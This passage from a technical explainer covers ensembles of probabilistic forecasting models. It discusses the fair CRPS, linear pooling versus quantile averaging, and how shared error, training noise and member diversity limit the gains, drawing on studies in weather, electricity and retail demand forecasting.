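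The fair CRPS removes the bias by leaving out the pairs that match a draw with itself, which means dividing the double sum by 2S(S − 1) instead of 2S². Its expected value is the score the forecast would get with unlimited draws.

### When the draws are not independent

This correction assumes that the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, shows what can go wrong otherwise. In the example, a weather model produces N simulations for each date, and an adjustment fitted to past dates multiplies the simulations' mean by a factor b and each simulation's distance from that mean by a factor c. If the simulations are already reliable, both factors should be 1.

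Minimising the fair CRPS gives different factors. If the predictable and unpredictable parts of the weather vary equally, Roberts's formulas give c = 1.23 for ten simulations and 2.37 for three. With two simulations, c has no best value because the score keeps improving as they move further apart. Minimising the ordinary CRPS gives values of c close to 1 in this example but shrinks the mean, with b = 0.91 for ten simulations. All these distortions disappear as N grows.

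The fair CRPS fails here because the corrected simulations all depend on the same sample mean and so are no longer independent. Stretching them around that mean increases their distances from one another more than their distances from the outcome. Roberts found the same kind of overdispersion in a neural network that corrects all the simulations jointly. A redesigned network that corrects each simulation separately kept its forecasts reliable, whether it was trained on three or nine simulations and whether it was applied to nine or 100.

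Pooled draws from several trained networks are also not quite independent draws from the pool, because each network contributes a fixed number. With 100 draws from each of five networks, the effect is negligible. With only one draw from each, every pair in the double sum compares two different networks, so the fair CRPS estimates the score of an ensemble of unlimited size instead of the five-member pool. It therefore omits the remaining training noise, d̄/(2M), where d̄ is the expected integrated squared difference between two members. For networks that differ as much as the two demand forecasts, this understates the pool's CRPS by 0.014 GW, or more than 1%. To avoid this bias, one can take at least two draws per network, estimate the average distance between draws separately for each pair of networks (including each network with itself), and weight all M² estimates equally.

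### A test on twelve data sets

In the 2026 version of their study, Schulz and Lerch, now with Lutz Köhler, measured the gains on twelve data sets. One contains wind gust forecasts, two are simulated, and nine are standard machine learning benchmarks. They range from 308 cases to almost 379,000. The networks output a normal distribution, a Bernstein quantile function or a histogram, and the researchers created the members in seven ways:

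- training separate networks from different random starting weights
- bagging, which also gives each network its own random resample of the training data
- BatchEnsemble, which trains the members together and lets them share weights to save computation
- three versions of dropout, which switches off random units of one trained network each time it makes a forecast
- a Bayesian neural network, which draws new weights for each forecast.

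Dropout and the Bayesian method need only one trained network, so adding members takes little extra compute. But neither method can average out the randomness in that network's training.

For each combination of data set, output type and method, the researchers split the data at random 20 times (five times for the two largest sets) and produced 20 members per split. They then combined even numbers of members, from 2 to 20, using the linear pool, plain quantile averaging, and quantile averaging with a fitted intercept, a fitted weight or both.

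The baseline for each combination was the average score of its members. Combining improved the CRPS in both cases examined in detail, which is expected because quantile averaging can never score worse than the average member, and neither can the linear pool, apart from sampling error. The useful findings are how the gain grows with the number of members and which combination gains more.

### The gain from each extra member

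Schulz and Lerch define the attainable gain as the difference between the members' average CRPS and the best CRPS found at any ensemble size and on any split of the data. Ensembles of two members achieved almost half of this gain, and ensembles of eight achieved about 90%. Beyond eight, each additional pair of members added only 1 or 2 percentage points.

These results are close to the predictions of the formula for interchangeable members. The formula gives an expected gain of (M − 1)/(2M) × d̄, so M members achieve a fraction 1 − 1/M of the gain from an unlimited number: 50% for two members, 88% for eight and 95% for twenty. Relative to the gain from twenty members, two members achieve 53% and eight achieve 92%. The observed shares are slightly lower, possibly because Schulz and Lerch divided by the best result they found, and the best of many noisy results tends to be partly due to luck.

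The shape of the curve did not depend systematically on the output type or on how the researchers created the members. This also agrees with the formula, in which disagreement between members determines the size of the gain but not the share of that gain that M members achieve.

Fitting an intercept and a weight raised the share for two members to almost 60%. The fit corrects errors that all members have in common, and that part of the improvement needs no additional members. But fitting also made the results more variable, and with few members the fitted versions were sometimes the worst of the five combinations.

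The linear pool's intervals became wider as the ensemble grew from two to ten members, then changed little. The extra width comes from the variance of the members' means. With M members, this variance is on average 1 − 1/M of its limit as M grows.

Schulz and Lerch recommend about ten members. Separate training from random starts generally gave the best and most stable scores, although they did not set out to rank the seven methods. Combining the forecasts did not change the ranking of the methods, and generally did not change that of the output types. Averaging is therefore unlikely to make up for a poor type of network.

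### Which combination gained more

Plain quantile averaging and the linear pool each won about half the comparisons for networks with normal or Bernstein output. Quantile averaging won about three quarters of the comparisons for histogram networks, which were more often underconfident. It also did better when the members came from a single trained network, and its share of wins tended to grow with the size of the data set. The pool won more often on the protein and wine data sets.

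The members' calibration explains much of this pattern. Schulz and Lerch related each combination's rank to the share of outcomes that fell inside the members' 90% intervals. The pool tended to rank best when that share was too low, meaning the members were overconfident, and quantile averaging tended to rank best when they were calibrated or underconfident. Among the five combinations, the pool usually came either first or last, so it is a riskier choice for someone who hasn't checked the members' calibration.

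The distance between the members' means did not affect which combination scored best. The gain over the average member generally grew with that distance, but it disappeared in a few cases where the means were extremely far apart. Those cases are probably not a reliable guide, because these combinations cannot score worse than the average member and more disagreement should increase the linear pool's gain.

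Combining the forecasts takes little time compared with training. Averaging the networks' outputs took at most two milliseconds for 819 test cases, but sampling from the linear pool of Bernstein networks could take more than 100 seconds because the researchers had to write a special sampler for it.

### The reduction in CRPS from random starts

The 2022 version of the study gives some direct figures for how much the score improves, which a forecaster cannot work out from a share of the attainable gain alone. Schulz and Lerch trained 100 networks of each output type to correct a weather model's forecasts of wind gusts over Germany, at lead times of 0, 6, 12 and 18 hours. The networks differed only in their random initialization and training batches. For each ensemble size from 2 to 40, they drew 20 random subsets of the 100 networks and combined the forecasts in each subset.

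For the parametric and Bernstein networks, the linear pool reduced the CRPS by up to 1.6% compared with the average network. Quantile averaging did better, and adding a fitted intercept improved it further. The researchers estimated the pool's CRPS from 1,000 draws, so its true gain is about 0.1 percentage points larger. Most of the improvement came from the first ten members, and adding more than twenty helped little.

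If an unlimited pool would reduce the CRPS by about 1.6%, the formula gives reductions of 0.8% for two members, 1.3% for five and 1.4% for ten. Going from ten to twenty would take ten more training runs and reduce the CRPS by only another 0.08%.

A rough formula shows how close these networks' forecasts must be. For calibrated normal forecasts with the same standard deviation σ, and with centres that typically differ by δ between two runs, an unlimited ensemble reduces the CRPS by a fraction of about

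δ²/(4σ²).

A reduction of 1.6% corresponds to a δ of about a quarter of σ. The two demand forecasts in the running example are half a standard deviation apart, which gives a limit of 6%. If training runs typically differ as little as the wind gust networks do, that example overstates the typical gain.

The study's simulations gave larger percentages, such as a gain of up to 16% for Bernstein networks on data with skewed noise. These are percentages of the gap between the average network and the best possible forecast, not of the whole CRPS. If a network is already within 5% of the optimum, closing 16% of the gap reduces its CRPS by less than 1%.

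Schulz and Lerch also tried dropout on the wind gust data. Averaging improved those forecasts too, but they were still substantially worse than those from an ensemble of separately trained networks. An ensemble's gain over its members is therefore a poor basis for choosing between methods, since averaging weak members can help a lot and still produce a bad forecast.

### Recurrent networks and the forecast horizon

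Published benchmarks of recurrent forecasters often report results for the averaged forecast but not for the single runs, which are needed to calculate the gain. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, trained DeepAR and three other kinds of network with three random seeds each and averaged their forecasts. By the formula, three seeds should give two thirds of the limiting gain. But the benchmark reports no CRPS for the individual seeds, so it does not show how much averaging improved DeepAR's score.

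It does report the standard deviation of the error between seeds, which a week ahead was at most 0.016 on a scaled error of about 0.7 to 0.8, or roughly 2%. This spread is a poor guide to the gain from averaging. The gain depends on how far apart the runs' daily forecasts are, and two runs can have the same average error and still disagree every day.

Forecasts normally widen with the horizon, which increases σ. The expression δ²/(4σ²) therefore suggests that the percentage gain grows with the horizon only if δ, the distance between the runs' forecasts, grows faster than σ. Anyone with two trained copies of DeepAR can check this by calculating their disagreement, D, at each horizon and dividing it by their average CRPS there. Using many draws from each copy keeps sampling noise from inflating D.

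DeepAR may also be a case where the linear pool helps more than quantile averaging. In Neupane's benchmark, its 80% intervals contained only 75% of outcomes over the first week, even after averaging over seeds. With recorded weather added as an input, coverage on day 30 was 52%. A linear pool would widen these intervals, but not by much if the three seeds' forecasts are similar.

### Separately tuned networks for electricity prices

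The members in the electricity price study by Marcjasz and colleagues differed in more than their random seeds. The researchers ran four separate searches over network settings, each with 2,048 trials, and used the best network from each search as a member. These networks had different inputs and very different sizes. One had more than 540,000 weights between its two hidden layers, and another had about 54,000.

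Each network forecast the German electricity price for each hour of the next day. The researchers retrained the networks every day on data from the previous 1,456 days and tested the forecasts on 554 days in 2019 and 2020. Some networks output normal distributions, and others output the more flexible Johnson's SU distributions.

The four searches produced networks whose errors on the tuning data were within 2% of one another, but whose test scores differed by up to 10%. The tuning results therefore gave little indication of which network to use. The networks' different settings probably explain more of the difference in test scores than luck in a single training run does, since each score covers hundreds of retrainings.

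| Combination of four networks | Score | Hours passing the 50% interval test | Hours passing the 90% interval test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, linear pool | 1.351 | 2 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Normal, quantile averaging | 1.348 | 13 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Johnson's SU, linear pool | 1.304 | 1 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Johnson's SU, quantile averaging | 1.299 | 14 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The scores are pinball losses averaged over 99 percentiles. This average is about half the CRPS, so percentage comparisons are unaffected. The interval tests check whether the share of prices inside the interval is consistent with its stated coverage.

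The two ways of averaging differ by less than 0.5% in score but much more in coverage. Quantile averaging gives far more reliable intervals here, but an operator who looked only at the CRPS would see almost no reason to prefer it.

Every ensemble beat all of its members. Marcjasz and colleagues place two benchmark methods, with scores of 1.399 and 1.412, between the ensembles and the single networks. The best single network therefore scores about 1.4, and the Johnson's SU ensemble improves on it by about 7%. Nitka and Weron, using the same forecasts, also found that every single network scored worse than the normal ensemble with quantile averaging. That result alone implies that this gain is at least 3.6%.

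This is much larger than the gain for wind gusts, even though it is measured against the best member rather than the average one. The different settings probably made the networks disagree more. The amount of training data may also matter, since each price network was trained on 1,456 days, while the wind gust networks in the 2026 study had about 253,000 training cases. The experiment does not separate these two explanations, so its 7% is not an estimate of the gain from changing random seeds.

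### Adding other types of model

Nitka and Weron added two forecasts from other methods to each set of four price-forecasting networks. Their most accurate ensemble included two forecasts based on linear regression, even though these were the least accurate individually. It also used fitted weights, which improved average accuracy slightly over equal weights but did not increase profits in a simulated battery-trading strategy. The largest ensembles, such as one with all twelve available forecasts, were significantly less accurate than the six-member ones.

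When members differ this much in quality, the gain over the average member can be misleading, because a user could choose the best model instead if past results identify it reliably. *The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025) allows comparisons with both the average member and the best model. Zanotti trained up to ten models on two retail sales datasets: M5, with daily sales of 30,490 Walmart products, and VN1, with weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. The models included linear regression, decision-tree methods and neural networks. Zanotti averaged the quantiles of the two to five most accurate models, and separately those of the two to five fastest.

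Neupane's benchmark covers daily electricity use in 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. Its main ensemble averages the quantiles of seven models: exponential smoothing, two tree methods, two neural networks trained on these homes, and the pretrained models Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. Neupane fixed the members before seeing any test results and scored forecasts from 48 starting dates.

The gains in the table come from the two studies' published scores: scaled pinball loss for the M5 retail data and approximate CRPS for the household data. Since the scores are rounded to three decimals, the M5 gains could be off by a few tenths of a percentage point.

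| Data and ensemble | Compared with the average member | Compared with the best member |
|---|---|---|
| M5, two most accurate models | 1.0% better | 0.8% better |
| M5, four most accurate models | 6.0% better | 2.0% better |
| VN1, two most accurate models | 8.1% better | 2.5% worse |
| VN1, five most accurate models | 8.1% better | 26% worse |
| Households, 1 day ahead | 3.3% better | 1.8% worse |
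| Households, days 1 to 7 | 3.4% better | 0.5% worse |
| Households, days 1 to 30 | 4.0% better | 0.5% better |

Zanotti concludes that ensembles consistently improve accuracy, particularly for probabilistic forecasts. The M5 results support this, but on VN1 one simple neural network had a lower pinball loss than all eight ensembles. Averaging did improve that network's point forecasts, with the two-model ensemble scoring about 5% better on squared error. So an ensemble can improve the point forecast and still have worse quantiles.

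The two most accurate M5 models were XGBoost and LightGBM. Both build forecasts from many small decision trees, so averaging them gained little. Adding linear regression and a neural network made the gain much larger, even though both were less accurate. But the four-model ensemble took six times as long to compute as XGBoost for a 2% improvement.

Some of the VN1 results need checking. The fastest pair, linear regression and XGBoost, had losses of 4.005 and 1.503. With quantile averaging, their ensemble's loss should be no higher than the average of the two, 2.754, but the reported loss is 4.388. The other three ensembles of fast models have the same problem. Zanotti may have summarised the scores across products with something other than a mean, or the calculation may contain an error. Until someone resolves this, the M5 results are the safer evidence.

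For the households, the ensemble's advantage over its average member grew slightly with the horizon. One day ahead, Chronos-2 was the best model, and Neupane found that it beat the ensemble by a statistically significant margin. Over the first week, the ensemble had the best average rank across homes but did not differ significantly from the pretrained models. Over 30 days, the ensemble had a slightly lower CRPS than every member.

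In these results, quantile averaging also corrected the members' slight overconfidence without widening the intervals. Over the first week, the ensemble's 80% intervals contained 81% of outcomes, compared with 78% for the average member. The ensemble's intervals were 17.8 kilowatt-hours wide, the same as its members' average.

Neupane built a second ensemble in which most members also received recorded weather for the days they were forecasting. Much of that record appears to repeat a single year's data, so it was probably wrong for the test period. Over the first week, adding the weather data raised the CRPS of the two neural networks by 9% and 11%, but the second ensemble's CRPS was only 0.6% higher than the first's. The second ensemble improved on its average member by 5.7%, compared with 3.4% for the first, because the weather data made the members worse and increased their disagreement.

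## Why the gain shrinks when members make the same errors

Averaging improves forecasts less when the members share more of their error. It reduced the CRPS by up to 1.6% for wind gust networks that differed only in their random seeds, and by about 7% for electricity price networks with separately tuned settings.

### Three parts of the error

Suppose the error in each member's mean forecast has three independent parts. The first is irreducible noise, with variance σ², which no forecaster could predict from the available information. The second, with variance c, is error that a better model could avoid. These two parts are the same for every member. The third is training noise, with variance v, which is independent from one training run to the next.

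One member's error therefore has variance σ² + c + v. Averaging M members reduces only the last part, which leaves

σ² + c + v/M.

The expected CRPS of a correct normal forecast is proportional to its standard deviation. If the forecaster refits the width after averaging, the CRPS therefore falls by the fraction

1 − √((σ² + c + v/M)/(σ² + c + v)).

The pinball loss falls by the same fraction at every level. The table gives the reduction for several cases with σ² = 1.

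| Shared error c | Training noise v | 2 members | 5 members | Very many members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 8.7% | 14% | 18% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The limit of the gain for many members can also be written as 1 − √ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two members' errors. With v = 0.1 and no avoidable shared error, ρ is 0.91. Even good networks normally have highly correlated errors, because every member misses the same unpredictable part of demand.

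When v is small, the limit is about half of v's share of the total error variance. The 1.6% gain for wind gusts implies that training noise made up only about 3% of the error variance. A forecaster can measure v by halving the mean squared difference between two networks' mean forecasts.

### When averaging gains little

Averaging gains little when the targets are noisy. If σ² is 4 instead of 1, training noise of v = 0.1 limits the gain to 1.2%. Noisy data can also make training runs differ more, so measuring v is safer than assuming it stays the same.

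Plentiful data and stable training both reduce v. With more past cases, fewer functions fit the data well, so different training runs produce more similar forecasts. Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained network probably has a similar effect, since they all start from the same weights.

A common bias, which might come from a missing input or an output distribution that is too symmetric for the data, also limits the gain. Jiang, Feng and colleagues likewise note in their survey *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods* (2025) that an ensemble improves little if its models are similar or have a bias in common. In the table, raising c from 0 to 0.5 cuts the limit from 4.7% to 3.2%. With c = 0, a very large ensemble removes all of the CRPS above the floor set by the noise, but with c = 0.5 it removes only 15%.

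### What makes members differ

Which errors the members share depends on how the members differ. If every network reads one week of history, they all miss a pattern that repeats monthly, even if their random seeds differ. If some of them read two months instead, not every network makes that error.

Suppose varying the networks' inputs and designs makes half of the shared error in the table's third row independent between members, without making any single network worse. Then c falls from 0.5 to 0.25, v rises from 0.1 to 0.35, and the limit on the gain rises from 3.2% to 11.6%.

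| What varies | Errors that averaging can reduce | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | Training noise | Errors of the common design remain |
| Random resamples of the training data | Training noise and dependence on particular past cases | Each network trains on only about 63% of the distinct cases |
| Length of the input history | Errors from too little or outdated history | Some lengths may forecast worse |
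| Architecture | Errors from one design's assumptions | Each design needs its own tuning |
| Subset of the training data | Errors from fitting very different series with one network | Each network may forecast other series badly |
| Dropout or other changes to one trained network | Only the variation that those changes introduce | Errors from that training run remain |

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random starting weights were enough in practice, even though resampling the data had inspired the method. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) studied image classifiers to find out why. They compared networks from separate training runs with snapshots from a single run, and with variants made by changing a trained network's weights or applying dropout.

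Networks from separate runs reached similar accuracy but disagreed about many individual images. Snapshots and variants of one run gave much more similar predictions, even when their weights were far apart. On photographs of house numbers, which the networks had not trained on, a measure of the distance between predicted probabilities was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for snapshots of one run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for three kinds of variant.

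Fort and colleagues also separately varied the starting weights and the order of the data, both of which depend on the random seed. Both changes made the predictions differ, but changing the starting weights had the larger effect. This supports the guess that predictions from fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network will differ less than those from networks trained from scratch. The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still uses Fort and colleagues' account to explain why deep ensembles do better than methods that explore the area around one solution.

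### Ensembles of very large networks

Even if random starts produce different functions, a single larger network might achieve the same result as averaging them. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study this using a simplified network whose hidden units have fixed random weights. Training adjusts only the weights that combine the units' outputs. The network has more hidden units than training cases, so it can fit every case exactly.

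Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many such networks makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide one. In the three-part model, c is the avoidable error of the infinitely wide network, and v is the error from having a limited, random set of hidden units.

Averaging five networks divides v by five. Making one network five times as wide has roughly the same effect, because v is approximately inversely proportional to the number of hidden units. So one wide network and five narrower ones with the same total number of units should have about the same error. The result is exact when training has no penalty on large weights and approximate when the penalty is small.

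This does not hold for small networks with fewer hidden units than training cases. Averaging them works like a penalty on large weights, which makes the predictions smoother and can reduce error in a way that adding units does not.

Dern and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on California house prices, with 12,000 training cases. Ensembles of networks with 256 units per layer had nearly the same error as single larger networks with the same total number of weights.

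The theory is more a reason for caution than a prediction about probabilistic forecasting, because it concerns networks that fit their training data exactly and output a single number. A probabilistic network that fitted every past value exactly would learn to forecast almost no uncertainty. Large pretrained forecasting models are also far from fitting their training data exactly, as they have many more observations than weights. Forecasters therefore need to test their own networks to find out whether one larger model matches an ensemble.

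In this theoretical model, disagreement between members measures how much a prediction would change if the network were wider. People often assume that members disagree most where training data is scarce, but disagreement matches the usual measure of uncertainty from scarce data only under special assumptions about the hidden units. If five networks disagree about demand on a cold public holiday, they may need more capacity, more such holidays in the training data, or both.

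### Generalists and specialists

In *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting*, Kayaalp, Türkmen and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of making members differ. They trained small versions of Chronos-Bolt, a pretrained forecaster that outputs nine quantiles. These versions had 1 to 9 million weights. One portfolio contained several generalists, which were all trained on the whole collection of series and differed only in their random seeds.

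Two other portfolios contained specialists. The researchers trained a generalist for 200,000 steps, then fine-tuned copies of it for 1,000 steps, each on a different part of the data. One portfolio split the data into five groups by frequency, such as hourly or weekly, and the other split it into six groups by subject, such as energy or retail. Both portfolios also included a generalist.

The researchers tested the portfolios on datasets that none of the models had trained on. For each dataset, they used a held-out stretch of history either to select one model or to set weights for averaging the models' quantiles. The table shows the weighted quantile loss relative to a single generalist model with 1 million parameters, where lower is better.

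| Portfolio | Method | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 9 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single generalist | None | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| Generalists | Weighted average | 0.987 | 0.951 | 0.939 | 0.919 |
| Generalists | One chosen model | 0.990 | 0.966 | 0.942 | 0.944 |
| Subject specialists | Weighted average | 0.957 | 0.936 | 0.932 | 0.915 |
| Subject specialists | One chosen model | 0.963 | 0.950 | 0.939 | 0.923 |
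| Frequency specialists | Weighted average | 0.926 | 0.898 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Frequency specialists | One chosen model | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.880 | 0.909 |

Averaging generalists reduced the loss by 1.3% to 4.1% compared with a single generalist of the same size, while averaging frequency specialists reduced it by 6.5% to 8.1%. Averaging subject specialists helped less. At 9 million weights, their average scored 0.915, barely better than the 0.919 for generalists that differed only by seed.

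Most of the frequency specialists' gain did not come from averaging. At two of the four sizes, choosing one model scored better than taking the weighted average. A network fine-tuned on hourly series is likely to be good at forecasting other hourly series, so the main task is choosing the right specialist.

Weighting the specialists equally raised the weighted quantile loss by 0.18 compared with the fitted weights, on a scale where the seasonal naive forecast scores 1. The loss of an equal-weight average of quantiles is never higher than the members' average loss, but here that average loss includes specialists' losses on series outside their specialty.

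### Why seeds matter less for pretrained models

Kayaalp and colleagues argue that training noise is a minor part of a pretrained forecaster's error. Such models make only a few passes through a very large training set, so they underfit it, and models trained from different seeds share the resulting errors. Averaging generalist models cannot reduce these errors, although specialist models can reduce them for one kind of series.

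They checked this by training ten generalists of each size with different seeds and testing them on 10,000 noiseless artificial series made from repeating patterns, trends and constants. Because the series have no noise, σ² is zero, so the squared error of the ten networks' average forecast estimates the shared error, and the variance between their forecasts estimates the training noise. The last column repeats the benchmark gain from the previous table for comparison.

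| Number of weights | Shared error | Training noise | Training noise as a share of the total | Benchmark gain from averaging generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 65.3 | 10.1 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 2 million | 49.0 | 12.3 | 20% | 2.7% |
| 4 million | 22.0 | 6.4 | 23% | 2.2% |
| 9 million | 20.1 | 8.4 | 29% | 4.1% |

Shared error was larger at every size, as the researchers expected. But their claim that training noise is negligible goes too far, because averaging the ten largest networks removed 29% of their mean squared error on these series. The gain on real data was smaller, partly because real series contain irreducible noise. The researchers' weighting method also typically kept only two or three models, so it averaged out less training noise than a larger ensemble could.

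Training noise also made up a larger share of the error in larger networks, because shared error fell faster than training noise as size increased. The benchmark gain from averaging generalists rose with size too, though not at every step. If this trend continued, seeds would matter more for larger pretrained models. It may not continue that far, because the largest network here has only 9 million weights, while many current forecasters have more than 100 million.

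### A blend of unlike pretrained models

Models from different organisations differ in architecture, training data and input length, so they might be expected to share fewer errors. In July 2026, the company Racine.ai published *RacineCast-1*, which averages the quantiles of four existing forecasters with fixed weights:

- 55% Toto-2.0-FnF
- 20% Toto-2.0-2.5B
- 20% TiRex-2
- 5% Chronos-2

These members overlap more than their names show. *Toto 2.0* (2026), from the monitoring company Datadog, describes Toto-2.0-FnF as an ensemble of ten pretrained models. It computes new weights for each forecast, which average 39% for the five Toto models combined and 32% for Chronos-2. RacineCast-1 as a whole therefore gives about 41% of its weight to the Toto family, 23% to Chronos-2, 20% to TiRex-2 and 16% to four other models.

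RacineCast-1 ranked first on GIFT-Eval when Racine.ai added it to the 7 July leaderboard. The ranking does not show how much it improved on its best member, because the order depends on average ranks across tasks, and a small improvement on many tasks can move a model up several places. Racine.ai fixed the recipes for 28 blends before testing and published one of them. If it chose that one by its benchmark score, luck probably contributed to the result.

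Later evidence suggests that any gain over Toto-2.0-FnF was small. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (November 2026) tests which GIFT-Eval entries are statistically distinguishable from the leader, which by then was a different system. When entries were ordered by the geometric mean of their CRPS ratios, one test could not distinguish either RacineCast-1 or Toto-2.0-FnF from the leader, while another placed both outside the leading group. Neither test compares the two directly, but RacineCast-1 got the same result as its main member in both.

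A related blend, *RacineCast-1-NC*, also includes FlowState and PatchTST-FM. But Toto-2.0-FnF already contains versions of both, so adding them mainly changes their weights and provides little new information.

The other three members scored similarly on their own. *$t_0$* (2026) lists CRPS ratios of 0.476 for Toto-2.0-2.5B, 0.478 for TiRex-2 and 0.485 for Chronos-2. Models with similar scores may still make different errors, since they could be good at different tasks.

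*Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning* (2026) averages Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0, TiRex-2 and a smaller Toto model with equal weights. On nine GIFT-Eval tasks covering computer systems, car parts and electricity use, the combined point forecast had an error 0.4% to 5% lower than the members' mean error. The combined forecast beat the best member only on daily electricity use, by 1.3%. On six tasks from one data centre company, the Toto model was always best, possibly because its training data includes many measurements from computer systems. Differences in architecture and training data thus reduced the error somewhat, but they also made some members consistently worse on a given task.

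### Why forcing members to differ can backfire

Disagreement determines the gain over the average member, but training networks to disagree more can make the ensemble worse. In the three-part model, more training noise alone always does. Suppose five members have σ² = 1, c = 0.5 and v = 0.1. If v triples to 0.3, the reduction in CRPS over a single member rises from 2.5% to 6.9%, but only because the members are worse. The ensemble's own error variance rises from 1.52 to 1.56.

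Wood and colleagues express the trade-off in a form that covers many scores:

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity.

The bias term here includes any irreducible noise. For squared error and independent training runs, average variance is v and diversity is v(1 − 1/M), so diversity never fully offsets the variance that produces it. Making members differ helps only if it also reduces the bias or makes their errors cancel more than independent errors would.

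How much worse the members can become before the change stops helping depends on whether they share the added errors. In the earlier example, different input lengths made half of the shared error independent, which cuts the error variance of a five-member ensemble from 1.52 to 1.32. If the new inputs also add an independent error to each member, the change still helps as long as the variance of that added error is below 1.0. If all members share the added error, its variance must be below 0.2.

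In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers. They trained the members of each ensemble together, with an added loss term that rewarded or penalised disagreement among them. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks but made 61% of the ensembles of large networks worse. Penalising it left 74% of the large-network ensembles about as good or better.

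On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an ordinary ensemble of three networks classified 71.5% of the test images correctly. Adding a strong reward for disagreement between the networks reduced this to 70.2%.

This happens because large classifiers are already confident and correct about most images. If all members give the right answer a probability near 1, at least one must move towards a wrong answer for them to disagree. The reward for disagreement cannot target only the images that the ensemble would get wrong, because nobody knows in advance which they are. Small networks can gain more from making different mistakes because they make more of them.

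Forecasts of quantities such as demand do not have this limit, because one network can forecast too much and another too little, and their errors can cancel. Abe and colleagues confirmed that rewarding disagreement could help large networks that predict numbers. But they also cite work in which training the members together led to degenerate solutions even for such networks. Anyone who rewards disagreement when training forecasters should check the ensemble's CRPS on new data.

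They also compared more than 1,000 ensembles of independently trained classifiers. When members were equally accurate, ensembles that mixed architectures did slightly better than ensembles with a single architecture. Using more accurate networks helped far more, even though those networks disagreed less with each other.

### When conditions change

A change in conditions can make averaging either more or less useful. During a record heatwave, the networks receive temperatures outside the range of their training data and may extrapolate differently. If v rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while the other parts stay the same, the limit on the gain rises from 4.7% to 18%. Fort and colleagues observed this kind of increase in disagreement when they distorted their test images more heavily. It was largest between networks from separate training runs, which fits earlier findings that deep ensembles perform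 better under such changes than variants of one network.

This comparison does not show that an ensemble is more robust than a single larger network. The equivalence Dern and colleagues derive holds for any test data, including data unlike the training set, so in their model a wider network would benefit in the same way.

Some changes do not show up in the inputs. On the first day of an unexpected lockdown, for example, all the networks receive an ordinary demand history and issue ordinary forecasts. If demand falls to 40 GW, the two demand forecasts with means of 50 and 51 GW have an average CRPS of 9.37 GW. The linear pool lowers this by only 0.4%, and quantile averaging lowers it by almost nothing.

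Once the lower demand appears in the history, the networks may respond differently, and averaging can help again. But pretrained models could still make similar errors. *Toto 2.0* lists sudden lasting changes in a series, extreme values and signals unlike the training data among the remaining weaknesses of pretrained forecasters. A blend made only of such models, like RacineCast-1, may share these weaknesses.

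Adding a member with different information is more promising. Krüger's two inflation forecasts, one from a survey and one from a statistical model, disagreed unusually strongly in the second quarter of 2020. This may be because the people surveyed knew about the lockdowns, while the model had only past data. An operator could similarly add a forecast from staff who know about a factory closure that is not yet in the demand record.

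## When a single model scores as well or better

The linear pool's CRPS is never higher than the average CRPS of its members, but it can be higher than that of the best member, so adding a poor forecaster can make the score worse. For example, staff who know about a factory closure have information that the networks lack, but their forecasts may be much worse on ordinary days. Training five networks also takes about five times as much computation as training one, and a single larger network might make better use of that computation.

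### How much worse a member can be

Suppose the better of two members has an average CRPS of S, and the weaker one's is higher by a gap g. With equal weights, the pool's CRPS is

S + g/2 − D,

so the pool beats the better member only if half the gap in their scores is smaller than their disagreement, D. For the two demand forecasts with means of 50 and 51 GW, D is 0.035 GW, so the weaker forecast's CRPS can be at most 0.070 GW higher, or about 6%.

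With a weight of w on the weaker member, the pool's CRPS is

S + wg − w(1 − w)d̄,

where d̄ is the average integrated squared difference between the two forecasts, or four times the equal-weight D. The best weight is

w* = ½ − g/(2d̄),

or zero if g is larger than d̄. The table applies this to the demand forecasts, for which d̄ is 0.140 GW.

| Gap g (GW) | Equal weights, compared with the better member | Best weight on the weaker member | Best weights, compared with the better member |
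|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 better | 50% | 0.035 better |
| 0.035 | 0.018 better | 38% | 0.020 better |
| 0.070 | no difference | 25% | 0.009 better |
| 0.105 | 0.018 worse | 13% | 0.002 better |
| 0.140 | 0.035 worse | 0% | no difference |

When the gap is between 0.070 and 0.140 GW, the pool needs unequal weights to beat the better member, and even then the improvement is small. If the gap is wider, the operator should drop the weaker member.

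### Simulated and real forecasters of unequal quality

Krüger ran three versions of the simulation in which three forecasters each see one signal. In the first version, the forecasters are equally good. In the other two, the third forecaster's CRPS is lower than the others', by about 12% in one and about 30% in the other. The fitted weights in the table are fixed weights estimated from 16 or 125 past cases.

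| Forecast | Equally good | One 12% better | One 30% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Pool, equal weights | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| Pool, weights fitted to 16 cases | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Pool, weights fitted to 125 cases | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The equal-weight pool scores better than the best forecaster when the difference is 12%, but not when it is 30%. In the last column, Krüger's formulas give the three forecasters an average CRPS of 1.29, which is 0.28 above the best. Their disagreement is only about 0.20, so the pool is 0.08 worse than the best forecaster. In the middle column, the average is 0.10 above the best and the disagreement is about 0.15, so the pool scores better.

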